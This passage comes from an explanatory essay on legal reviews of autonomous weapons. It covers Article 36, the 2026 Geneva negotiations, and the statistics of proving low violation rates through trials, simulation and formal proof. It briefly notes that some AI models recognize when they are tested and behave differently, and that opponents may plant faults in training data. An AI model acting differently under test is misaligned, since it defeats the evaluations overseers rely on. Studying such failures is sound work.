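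The vehicle-hunting machine does some of that work itself, because its network identifies which vehicles belong to the class the commander wants to attack. If the reviewers treat target selection as the user's responsibility, as they would with a rifle, the commander alone has to judge how well the network identifies vehicles, probably from a summary and shortly before an attack.

Reviewers also need different evidence for the network than for a rifle. A test engineer can measure how widely a rifle's shots scatter at 300 metres and expect the same scatter whether the target is a soldier or a nurse. The network's errors depend on what it is shown, so the reviewers have to ask what it will encounter and how it responds to each kind of vehicle.

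For such systems, the Lieber Institute article adds the rules on conducting attacks to the traditional rules on weapons. It also recommends the lawyer Damian Copeland's approach, in which reviewers ask whether international law regulates each of a system's functions. The vehicle-hunting machine navigates, detects vehicles, classifies them, fires and shuts down when its time is up. The law of armed conflict barely regulates how it navigates, but classification is part of verifying the target. Shutting down on time matters too, because the commander's judgment about the attack covers only the period the commander set.

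Proportionality is harder to assess in a review because the reviewers don't know which attacks the army will carry out, so they cannot weigh the civilian harm of a particular strike against its military advantage. They can, however, identify a weapon that makes excessive harm more likely. Buchan's example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes. Attacks there are close to families and neighbours, and some targets are low-ranking, so the advantage of killing them may be small. He would have the reviewers warn commanders about this and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a less destructive munition.

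### Approval, refusal and conditions

Reviewers can find that a weapon's normal use is lawful, that it is unlawful in all circumstances, or that it is lawful only within limits. The words "some or all circumstances" in Article 36 allow for conditions. The ICRC guide recommends writing these conditions into the army's rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. Australia's 2024 guide lets reviewers find that a weapon's use is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

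The conditions that a review sets can depend on the ammunition. Buchan holds that reviewers should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures, or vehicles with no people in them, because burning people could cause unnecessary suffering. If the vehicle-hunting machine carried incendiary munitions, it would have to confirm that a tank was empty, which its cameras could hardly do from outside.

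A reviewer can also set conditions based on test results. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where its use can comply with the principle of distinction.

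This is a good example partly because the conditions are easy to check. A commander can check the weather forecast and set a speed limit. A condition like "no ambulances on this road" is harder to check because it requires information about the enemy's medical services, civilian hospitals and the day's casualties, and it may stop being true an hour after activation.

The reviewers also know about the vehicle's weakness in bad weather only because someone tested it in those conditions. They cannot warn about a weakness that no test has revealed. The Australian wording starts from general lawfulness and adds considerations, which suits a weapon whose behaviour people understand. For an opaque network, it would be safer to start from no approval and permit use only in the conditions tested. That would protect civilians from unknown weaknesses, but it would considerably limit the weapon's military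 use, since real battles rarely match the conditions of a trial.

Buchan expects technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict the system to defence or to stable, predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its use. If these measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may refuse approval. With constant human control, the army would no longer be using the system as an autonomous weapon, so the reviewers would have approved a different use from the one proposed.

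Reviewers who conditionally approved the vehicle-hunting machine would be asserting that people can use it lawfully within the stated limits. They need not state a violation rate. If the file contains one, such as one wrongful strike in 5,000 encounters, the reviewers still have to decide whether it is low enough, and Article 36 sets no threshold. Lawyers in two countries could follow the same steps with the same file and reach different conclusions.

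According to the Lieber Institute article, states that conduct reviews generally treat the result as legal advice, which decision-makers consider alongside technical, operational, strategic and ethical advice. A finding that normal use would be unlawful should override advice in favour of the weapon. If the finding is favourable, decision-makers can still reject the weapon for other reasons. A favourable finding also does not settle whether any later attack is lawful, because that depends partly on facts that did not exist at the time of the review.

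Conditions are useful only if the people who activate the weapon know them. Buchan reports that several participants at a 2023 expert meeting wanted users and their legal advisers to know what operational conditions, command arrangements and threats the reviewers had assumed. An adviser who knows these assumptions can notice when an operation differs from them.

### Few known reviewers and fewer published reviews

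Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews, according to a 2019 figure that Buchan cites. Even if all of them belonged to the Protocol, they would be only about one in nine of its 175 parties. Governments conduct reviews in secret, so the true number could be higher, but Buchan concludes that many parties probably do not fulfil their obligation.

The United States and Israel conduct reviews, although neither has joined the Protocol. The United States does so as a matter of policy, requires additional approvals for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, and expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the "best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons, but has not accepted that customary law requires them. These positions and the small number of parties known to follow the article weaken the argument that it binds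 every state.

Another possible basis for requiring weapons reviews is Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. Buchan thinks that to meet this duty, a state must review a weapon before fielding it. But he considers the duty narrower than Article 36 because it does not apply when a weapon is still being studied and covers only the law of armed conflict.

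Britain and Australia have published accounts of their procedures, but states often classify the reviews themselves. Classification protects military secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers received adequate data or whether anyone followed their conditions. Buchan reports doubts about whether some states conduct rigorous reviews, or any at all. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices. In 2022 six countries, including Australia, Britain and the United States, submitted a joint list of good practices to the Geneva talks. A state could follow such a list without revealing the result of any review.

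### Essential but insufficient

In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026), Goussac and Liivoja, the two international lawyers who also wrote the Lieber Institute article, call reviews essential but insufficient. They consider reviews essential partly because international law requires them. Like Buchan, they rely on common Article 1 as well as Article 36, but they see common Article 1 as the better basis for reviewing systems that change after the army fields them, because it is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use.

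Their other reason is that states have no international inspection system for military AI comparable to those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Without one, national reviews are the main way for a state to ensure that its systems can be used lawfully and to show this to others. Goussac and Liivoja accept that states will keep the results and technical details secret. They think a state can still build confidence by being open about procedure, for example by explaining when it conducts reviews and which standards it applies.

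On the other side, they argue that military AI has several features that make reviews less effective:

- It has so many uses that reviewers may need to apply very different parts of the law, and whether a use is lawful often depends on the circumstances more than on the design.
- Developers keep retraining and updating it, so an approval given on one date may not cover the system that soldiers use later.
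- It can be opaque, perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, or contain faults that an opponent has planted in its training data and that ordinary tests would miss.
- Private companies hold much of the information that reviewers need, and may withhold it to protect trade secrets or avoid liability.

A determined government could reduce some of these problems, for instance by having its defence ministry refuse to buy a system unless the company handed over its test data. But the last reason Goussac and Liivoja give, which they consider more fundamental, is that a review applies the law as it stands. Reviewers cannot settle what standards should govern military AI, how much human involvement the law should require, or which uses states should prohibit.

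Human Rights Watch is more pessimistic about the evidence in its June 2026 briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The briefing covers AI that helps people choose targets and expressly excludes autonomous weapons, but its argument about testing applies at least as strongly to a system that also fires. Human Rights Watch contends that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. Formal verification is difficult to apply to probabilistic systems, so testers rely mainly on simulations and operational trials, which give only a partial picture of how a system might fail. If nobody can explain a system's outputs, engineers may also struggle to find the source of a failure. Data from one war may be unsuitable for predicting performance in another.

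Human Rights Watch concludes that where testing cannot keep up, legal reviews and decisions in the field both lack enough information. Withdrawing a faulty system later is not a sufficient safeguard, because by then the army will have tested it on real people. The group wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have rules and guarantees in place.

Goussac and Liivoja share most of these concerns about reliability but still regard reviews as the main check states have. Their position is compatible with much of the criticism, since even Human Rights Watch calls the duty to review an important mechanism for bringing out the information that attackers need. Abolishing reviews would not improve the test data, and it would remove the reviewer, who is one of the few people with a reason to ask for it.

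The practical disagreement is about what happens when the data is poor. If the engineers have to satisfy the reviewers, as Buchan proposes, missing evidence counts against approval, and the reviewers can cite the criticism from Human Rights Watch as a reason to refuse. But if the reviewers have to approve a system by its delivery date with whatever evidence they have, the review may only give legal approval to an untested system. Article 36 does not specify how much evidence a state needs, and because reviews are secret, outsiders can rarely tell which kind of review took place.

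### The Geneva text

The Geneva talks gave states a chance to agree on some of the missing standards. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS wrote that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in addition to fulfilling their legal obligations, and encouraged them to share their practices voluntarily. It also called for testing with realistic simulations, but did not require weapons to be predictable or reliable. At the March session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected to describing reviews as additional to legal obligations, since Article 36 already makes them a legal duty for its parties. The campaign wanted the whole list of measures to become the basis for binding rules.

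By July the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In August the ICRC urged states to keep these requirements, which in its view helped put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

Delegates then argued about how predictable a weapon had to be. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, Australia asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". It wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and ensure compliance with the law. Singapore also wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently", and noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard the text would set. Britain proposed "sufficiently predictable" and said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning.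 Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, saying that any responsible commander would want them.

The qualifier "sufficiently" makes a large difference for a stochastic policy. Without it, a strict reader could demand that users know what the machine will do in each encounter, which is impossible when the policy chooses its actions at random. With it, a well-tested violation rate might be enough, depending on what the prediction is for. A prediction that the machine will wrongly attack about one vehicle in 5,000 may be sufficient for deciding whether to buy it but not for deciding whether to activate it near a hospital.

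Delegates also disagreed about testing. Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduced the actual circumstances of use, and Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat. Britain would have required simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might sometimes show how a weapon performs.

On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcripts, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the disputed terms as agreed concepts in the law of armed conflict, and he had added explanations to bridge the differences. That afternoon, Chile expressed regret that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three requirements.

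The next day Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that each state would conduct legal reviews in line with its own obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Other governments therefore could not use the report to demand the material they would need to check a Turkish review.

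The group adopted its report by consensus at its 4 September session. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This ended the argument over "sufficiently", because the requirements the word would have qualified were gone. According to the same account, the final version also cut references to design and development and narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. Article 36 itself remains broader on both points. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but still considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

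Some of the idea behind the deleted words survived. The adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to In den Bosch in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Reviewers could reasonably use that requirement to ask for test results, but not to tell a manufacturer how accurate the results have to be.

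The November Review Conference left that question to the experts, who will draft an instrument without knowing whether it will be binding. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Even a binding instrument would leave the reviews to national lawyers unless states also agreed to let others see the evidence.

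## What trials can show about the rate of violations

Article 36 sets no pass mark, so reviewers must decide what the test results for the vehicle-hunting machine prove. They can answer part of that question by calculating, from the number of trials and violations, which violation rates are implausible. This calculation assumes that the trials were independent and resembled the machine's actual use, and both conditions are hard to meet for a weapon.

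### How many clean trials

Suppose testers present the machine with one vehicle at a time and it commits no violation. If its violation rate is *p*, the probability of no violation is 1 − *p* in one trial and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in *n* independent trials. A machine with a rate of 1 per cent would complete 100 trials without a violation 37 per cent of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence against that rate. For 299 trials, the probability is less than 5 per cent.

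In general, testers can exclude rates above *p* at confidence 1 − δ once (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no greater than δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − *p*)

| Violation rate to exclude | Clean trials needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.02 per cent (one in 5,000) | 14,978 |
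| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

Roughly, *n* trials without a violation exclude violation rates above 3/*n*. No number of such trials excludes every rate above zero, so trials can't support a certificate that the system will never break the law.

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. A machine with a violation rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the 299-trial test at most one time in twenty. A machine that has passed is not necessarily 95 per cent likely to have a lower rate, because that probability also depends on how common low rates are among such machines. For example, if a factory made only machines with rates of 1 per cent or more, every machine that passed would still have such a rate.

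Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to language models, where each trial is a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. One widely used test set has 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of answering all 520 without giving a harmful answer.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours one violation rate over another twice as large. After 520 clean trials, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 towards a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent, but by a factor of only 1.3 towards 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent. Such tests are therefore good evidence about common failures, though very poor evidence about rare ones, and Kaur rejects the view that they are worthless.

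How much evidence to require depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a regulator considers approving an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds, then under Kaur's rule the odds must shift by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials to favour a violation rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent, and 92,097 if both rates are a hundred times smaller. Somebody still has to judge the relative harm of a wrongful attack, because statistics can't determine it.

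### Trials with violations and wrong decisions

A trial with some violations still gives an upper bound. The exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound for *k* violations in *n* trials is the value of *p* at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer violations equals δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials are violations. With no violations, the equation reduces to the formula for clean trials. A single violation in 299 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the testers would need 473 trials with at most one violation.

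In the earlier example, the machine made ten errors in 1,000 encounters, all of them attacks on ambulances. The upper bound on its overall error rate is about 1.7 per cent, and for the 990 other vehicles it is 0.3 per cent. The same method gives a lower bound of 74 per cent for ambulances, since the machine attacked all ten. Even if it had spared all ten, the testers could have excluded only rates above 26 per cent, so they could not have ruled out a machine that attacks one ambulance in ten.

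A test can lead to two kinds of wrong decision: approving a machine that exceeds the limit and rejecting one that meets it. The 299-trial test protects well against wrongful approval but often rejects good machines. One with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for controlling both errors:

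*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

The limit is *p*₀, *p* is the rate the developers expect to achieve, α is the accepted risk of rejecting a machine with rate *p*, and β is the accepted risk of approving one with rate *p*₀. The *z* terms come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a risk of 5 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, an expected rate of 0.5 per cent and both risks at 5 per cent, the test needs 3,129 trials, and the machine would pass with up to 22 violations. A ministry might find it awkward to announce that a weapon had passed after 22 wrongful attacks on test targets, but that result would be stronger evidence that its rate was close to 0.5 per cent than 299 trials with no violations.

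A sequential test can save time because the testers evaluate the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s. To choose between violation rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the testers keep a running ratio of the probability of the results at the higher rate to their probability at the lower rate. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by about 0.991, and each violation multiplies it by ten. If the risks of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting the machine are both set at 5 per cent, the testers approve it when the ratio falls below 1/19 and reject it when the ratio exceeds 19.

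A machine with no violations passes after 326 trials. One violation delays approval until trial 581, and two within the first 185 trials lead to rejection. On average, the test takes roughly 390 trials for a machine with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent and 190 for one with a rate of 1 per cent. A test with a fixed number of trials and similar protection against error would take 628.

These guarantees hold only if the testers set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a machine fails the 299-trial test, the developers adjust it and the testers repeat the test. If the violation rate stays at 1 per cent, each attempt has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and after fourteen attempts the machine is more likely than not to have passed at least once. Reviewers should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed and what happened to those results.

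### Separate conditions

The ambulance example is a good reason to set a limit for each kind of encounter. Five types of vehicle, by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain, make twenty conditions. Requiring 299 clean trials in each condition takes 5,980 trials in total and gives twenty chances to approve the machine wrongly. If the machine's violation rate were 1 per cent in every condition, it would have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one test.

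The usual remedy is to divide the error allowance among the tests. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) prescribes this for any safety argument that relies on several test results. With twenty conditions, each test gets an allowance of 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Each then needs ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99, rounded up to 597, trials without a violation, for a total of 11,940.

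The division matters most when an army may approve whichever conditions pass, as reviewers do when they give conditional approval. If the army commits beforehand to fielding the machine only if all twenty tests succeed, 299 trials per test are enough, because any bad condition would have to pass its own test. But few procurement offices would keep that commitment, since it requires giving up the whole machine over one bad result.

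Dividing the allowance requires only a moderate increase in trials, since doubling the number per condition reduces the risk of a wrong approval by a factor of twenty. The number of conditions is the more serious problem because it grows quickly. Adding snow to the weather raises it from twenty to thirty, and adding three levels of smoke then raises it to ninety.

### Base rates and repeated use

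Even an accurately measured error rate can mislead a commander about the next strike. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones, and the machine attacks everything that the detector flags. The proportion of correct strikes depends on the traffic:

| Per 10,000 vehicles | Half are military | One in a hundred is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles attacked | 4,750 | 95 |
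| Civilian vehicles attacked | 50 | 99 |
| Share of strikes that are correct | 99 per cent | 49 per cent |

The detector has the same error rates on both roads. On the second road, there are so many civilian vehicles that the 1 per cent it wrongly flags outnumber the military vehicles it finds. A vehicle flagged there is more likely to be civilian than military, so a commander who knew only that it had been flagged could not meet even Norway's more-likely-than-not standard.

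A certificate also has to state whether its rate is per encounter or per strike. The proportion of encounters that end in a wrongful attack is only twice as high on the civilian road as on the other road (1 per cent compared with 0.5), but the proportion of strikes that are wrongful rises from 1 to 51 per cent. For 99 per cent of strikes on the civilian road to be correct again, the developers would have to reduce the false-flag rate to about one in 10,000. Showing that they had done so would require about 31,000 encounters with civilian vehicles without a false flag.

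Even a low violation rate can make a violation likely over repeated use. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent uses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the rate would have to be about one in 19,500. Demonstrating such a rate would take about 58,000 trials without a violation. An army with hundreds of copies of a machine could reach 1,000 uses in days.

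### Trials that are not independent

The figures so far assume that each trial adds new information. An engineer who replays one encounter 299 times with a fixed random seed has in effect run one trial. Changing the seed each time shows how often the policy fires in that encounter, but not how often it fires in any other.

Less extreme repetition also reduces the evidence. Suppose the testers use twelve sites and run 25 vehicles past the machine at each. Results from the same site tend to be similar because they share a background, light and road. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones. If they are all clean, the upper bound on the violation rate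 is a little over 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for 300 independent trials. Kaur warns that this use of the correction is only a rough approximation, but correlation always makes a clean result more likely.

Reports often leave out the information needed to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four bad cases among 328 prompts. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from the card.

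Patel and Jung show how much the choice of unit can matter. They studied neural networks that detect cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Their method rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and they asked whether a threshold chosen under one condition would keep errors within a limit under another. They used two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

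When the researchers counted each frame as a trial, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. When they counted each continuous recording as one trial, only five did, all at a loose limit of 10 per cent. At a limit of 1 per cent, their method needs 299 clean trials to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, too few even to choose the threshold. A manufacturer of the vehicle-hunting machine could make the mistake of counting frames as trials, and present one afternoon of video as thousands of tests.

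### Whether the test resembles the use

A large independent sample can still come from the wrong population. Wiesbrock gives the example of a network that recognizes cats with 95 per cent accuracy and dogs with 85 per cent. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94 per cent accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86 per cent, though neither has made a mistake. With the proportions that Wiesbrock gives for Germany, about four cats to three dogs, a customer there would experience 90.7 per cent accuracy.

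To prevent this, Wiesbrock proposes a formal model of the operating conditions. Engineers list what can occur, such as types of track, signals and weather, divide each into classes, and assign probabilities to the classes. They also describe how the classes depend on one another, so that the model doesn't put skiers in hot, dry regions. A computer then draws test cases from the model in realistic proportions. Engineers can also re-weight old test results to fit the model, but this changes how much statistical confidence the results provide and can't make up for a class that the old tests left out.

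Separate limits are needed even with realistic proportions. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector meets an overall limit of one missed person in 100 million, even though it misses people with dark skin at twice that rate. He therefore requires the limit to hold for each group.

Nobody has statistics on the traffic in next year's war like those Germany has on dogs. Kaur points out that unless some assumption links the test conditions to the conditions of use, a test without violations places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The violations could all lie in situations that the testers almost never sampled but that are common on the battlefield.

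Testing each condition separately helps with this. Patel and Jung note that if the violation rate is below 1 per cent in every condition, it is below 1 per cent in any mixture of them. An enemy who sends more trucks at night changes the mixture but can't push the average above that limit. This is a much better basis for a certificate than a guess about future traffic. But it still depends on night-time trucks on the battlefield resembling those in the test, and they won't if the enemy paints them or covers them with branches.

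The lidar study tested three changes of condition, each in both directions: between near and far, between clear weather and rain, and between one dataset and detector and the other. At a limit of 1 per cent wrong detections, one of the two uncertainty measures failed consistently when Patel and Jung moved its threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. Some changes of distance also broke the limit, depending on how the researchers divided the data. Rain broke only the looser limits. All these failures come from counting by frames, so they are only suggestive. When counted by recordings, the data could not show whether the thresholds worked.

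In the study, errors in rain rose above the 10 per cent limit, but a common summary measure of how well the network separates right from wrong detections did not get worse. A reviewer who saw only that measure would have missed the problem. The thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit after a change of condition kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. A weapon using such a threshold could hold fire on most enemy vehicles. An army might then loosen the threshold after the test, and the test result would no longer apply. Rejected detections could also endanger civilians directly if the weapon used the same detector to check for cars near its target.

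Changes to the system itself cause similar problems. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Two of these are that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process and that old results remain valid until somebody declares a change. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions because they choose their own tools and sources and keep a memory. An agent that accumulates memory can differ from the one that passed the test even if nobody has updated it. Its errors are also correlated, because each step influences the next, and this can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

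The vehicle-hunting machine avoids some of these problems because its network is frozen and its task is narrow. Richard and colleagues also inferred most of the problems from how agents work rather than measuring them in trials. They think testers can still support narrow claims, such as claims about performance within a bounded mission, if the evidence has defined expiry conditions and somebody is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This recommendation fits the machine well. For example, its 299 trials were run with one camera, so they should stop counting as evidence when the army installs another.

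Kaur notes that some AI models can also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Test results are therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

### How far to trust a simulation

Testers will simulate most of the 30,000 encounters, because staging them all with real vehicles is impractical. Civil aviation has long used such simulations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, describes how engineers built the simulations. They extracted encounters between aircraft from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, and fitted a statistical model that preserves relationships between variables such as altitude and speed. They then generated encounters from the model and counted how often two aircraft came within 500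 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The engineers also checked the simulation against real flights. During the development of one system, ACAS Xa, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters. The engineers used the data to correct and validate the simulation, and found several performance problems. They did not treat the flights as proof that the system was safe, since 279 encounters would have been far too few for that. Later, crews flew with the system across the United States for nine months in unscripted conditions. These flights showed that, even after the simulation and scripted tests, the alerting logic still needed updates and the tracking software needed further adjustment.

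A weapons developer could copy much of this procedure. The testers would stage a few hundred encounters with real vehicles, recreate them in the simulator, and compare the network's behaviour in each pair. If the network fires on a real farm truck but not on the simulated one, the simulation has missed the kind of error the tests are meant to detect. More simulated runs would not help, because they reduce only the uncertainty from chance. A million clean runs would give a very precise estimate of the violation rate in the simulator, but the real rate could differ if, for example, the simulator left out mud on ambulances.

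But aviation has two advantages that an army lacks. Radar had recorded real encounters in the airspace where the system would fly, and other pilots were not trying to defeat it. The closest thing to those recordings for autonomous weapons is a set of invented situations. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes military operations in fictional wars. Each scenario has variables, such as the reliability of intelligence or the presence of civilians, with favourable, adverse and uncertain versions. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, there are 43 scenarios covering land, sea and air. Testers could use them to check whether they had forgotten an important condition, but they would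 still have to decide how often each one occurs.

### Looking for rare violations

If violations are very rare, even a simulator may be too slow to estimate their rate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* gives the example of a one-in-a-billion event, which takes billions of simulated encounters to estimate reliably. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures in AI systems, likewise describes estimating such small probabilities as essential for safety certification, but computationally infeasible by direct simulation.

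One solution is importance sampling, in which testers make dangerous situations more common in the test and correct for this afterwards. The confusing farm trucks from the first example make up one vehicle in a hundred, and the machine fires on 2 per cent of them. An ordinary test of 1,000 encounters would include about ten such trucks and probably no wrongful strikes. If the testers instead make half of the 1,000 vehicles confusing trucks, they can expect ten strikes. The trucks are then fifty times as common as in real traffic, so each strike counts as one-fiftieth of a strike. Ten strikes would give an estimate of 10/50 divided by 1,000, or one in 5,000, which is the true rate.

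The method depends on knowing where the dangerous situations are and how common they really are. If the testers leave out ambulances, their estimate will be too low, and the results won't show the error. If they include too few, a single strike on an ambulance can carry so much weight that it dominates the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this instability in tests of language models, where it can occur even though the altered test produces many more failures. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), have guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples. They still need a realistic starting distribution, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have one.

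Testers can also search for failures without estimating how common they are. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. The researchers then trained a program to choose errors that would cause a crash, and 94.6 per cent of its 300 runs ended in one. A different search method, designed to find more varied and more likely failures, produced nine collisions in 300 runs. The researchers judged that in four of these the truck could not have braked in time and that the other five were failures of the driving software.

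The 94.6 per cent figure measures how good the search program is at causing crashes, and is almost no help in estimating how often the truck would crash on a road. The 2,000 ordinary runs do put an upper bound of about 0.15 per cent on the crash rate, but only for this manoeuvre and for the deliberately high sensor errors that the researchers assumed.

Both kinds of result would be useful to a weapons reviewer. A single failure found by searching disproves the claim that the machine never breaches a rule, and commanders can learn from it what to avoid. But a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because it may have missed the fault. Kaur suggests measuring this risk by running the same search on a system known to have the fault. For the vehicle-hunting machine, the developers could train one copy to attack ambulances and see whether the search finds that behavior.

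### Legal questions that a trial cannot score

To count violations, testers need to know for each encounter whether firing would have been unlawful. This is easy when they know the answer before the trial starts, as they do for an ambulance on medical duty, a working tank with its crew inside, or a boundary that the machine must not cross.

Other questions have no answer that the testers could write down beforehand as a fact:

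- whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage;
- whether destroying a borrowed truck would offer a definite military advantage at that moment;
- whether another precaution was feasible, given the other weapons and the intelligence available to the attacker;
- whether the commander had good enough reasons to activate the machine.

A trial can measure how accurately the machine counts people near a target, how far its missile lands from the aiming point, and how quickly it responds to an order to abort. These measurements would improve a commander's estimate of civilian harm but would not establish how much harm is excessive.

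Testers can devise their own score for proportionality. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes testing an autonomous weapon by running a digital copy of it through simulated situations, with weights for considerations that include proportionality and the protection of friendly forces. A computer can calculate such a score for thousands of attacks. But a weapon that does well with one set of weights may do badly with another, and the treaty contains no weights. A low violation rate would then show only that the weapon's attacks were acceptable under the weights someone chose.

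Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately leave these judgments open. Their scenarios include legal questions but no answers, and users have to supply their own weapons, rules of engagement and legal interpretations. For every scenario, they ask whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. A trial could compare how often each weapon attacks ambulances. For proportionality, testers would first need a set of correct answers, and it is uncertain whether experts would agree on one.

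## What mathematical proof can show

A mathematical proof can cover every possible situation, even when there are infinitely many, whereas trials cannot show that a violation rate is zero. Formal verification needs a precise specification and a model, which is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings change from one step to the next. The proof shows that every possible run of the model meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. It applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

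### From a rule to a formula

Many rules of conduct refer to time. The vehicle-hunting machine must hold fire until its commander activates it, and it must stop attacking when its time runs out. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation that Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not" (¬):

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
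| G *a* | *a* is true at every step from now on |
| F *a* | *a* is true at some step, now or later |
| *a* U *b* | *a* stays true until *b* becomes true |

The arrow means "if … then". The rule that the machine may fire only inside its area becomes G(fire → inside), and the time limit becomes G(expired → ¬fire).

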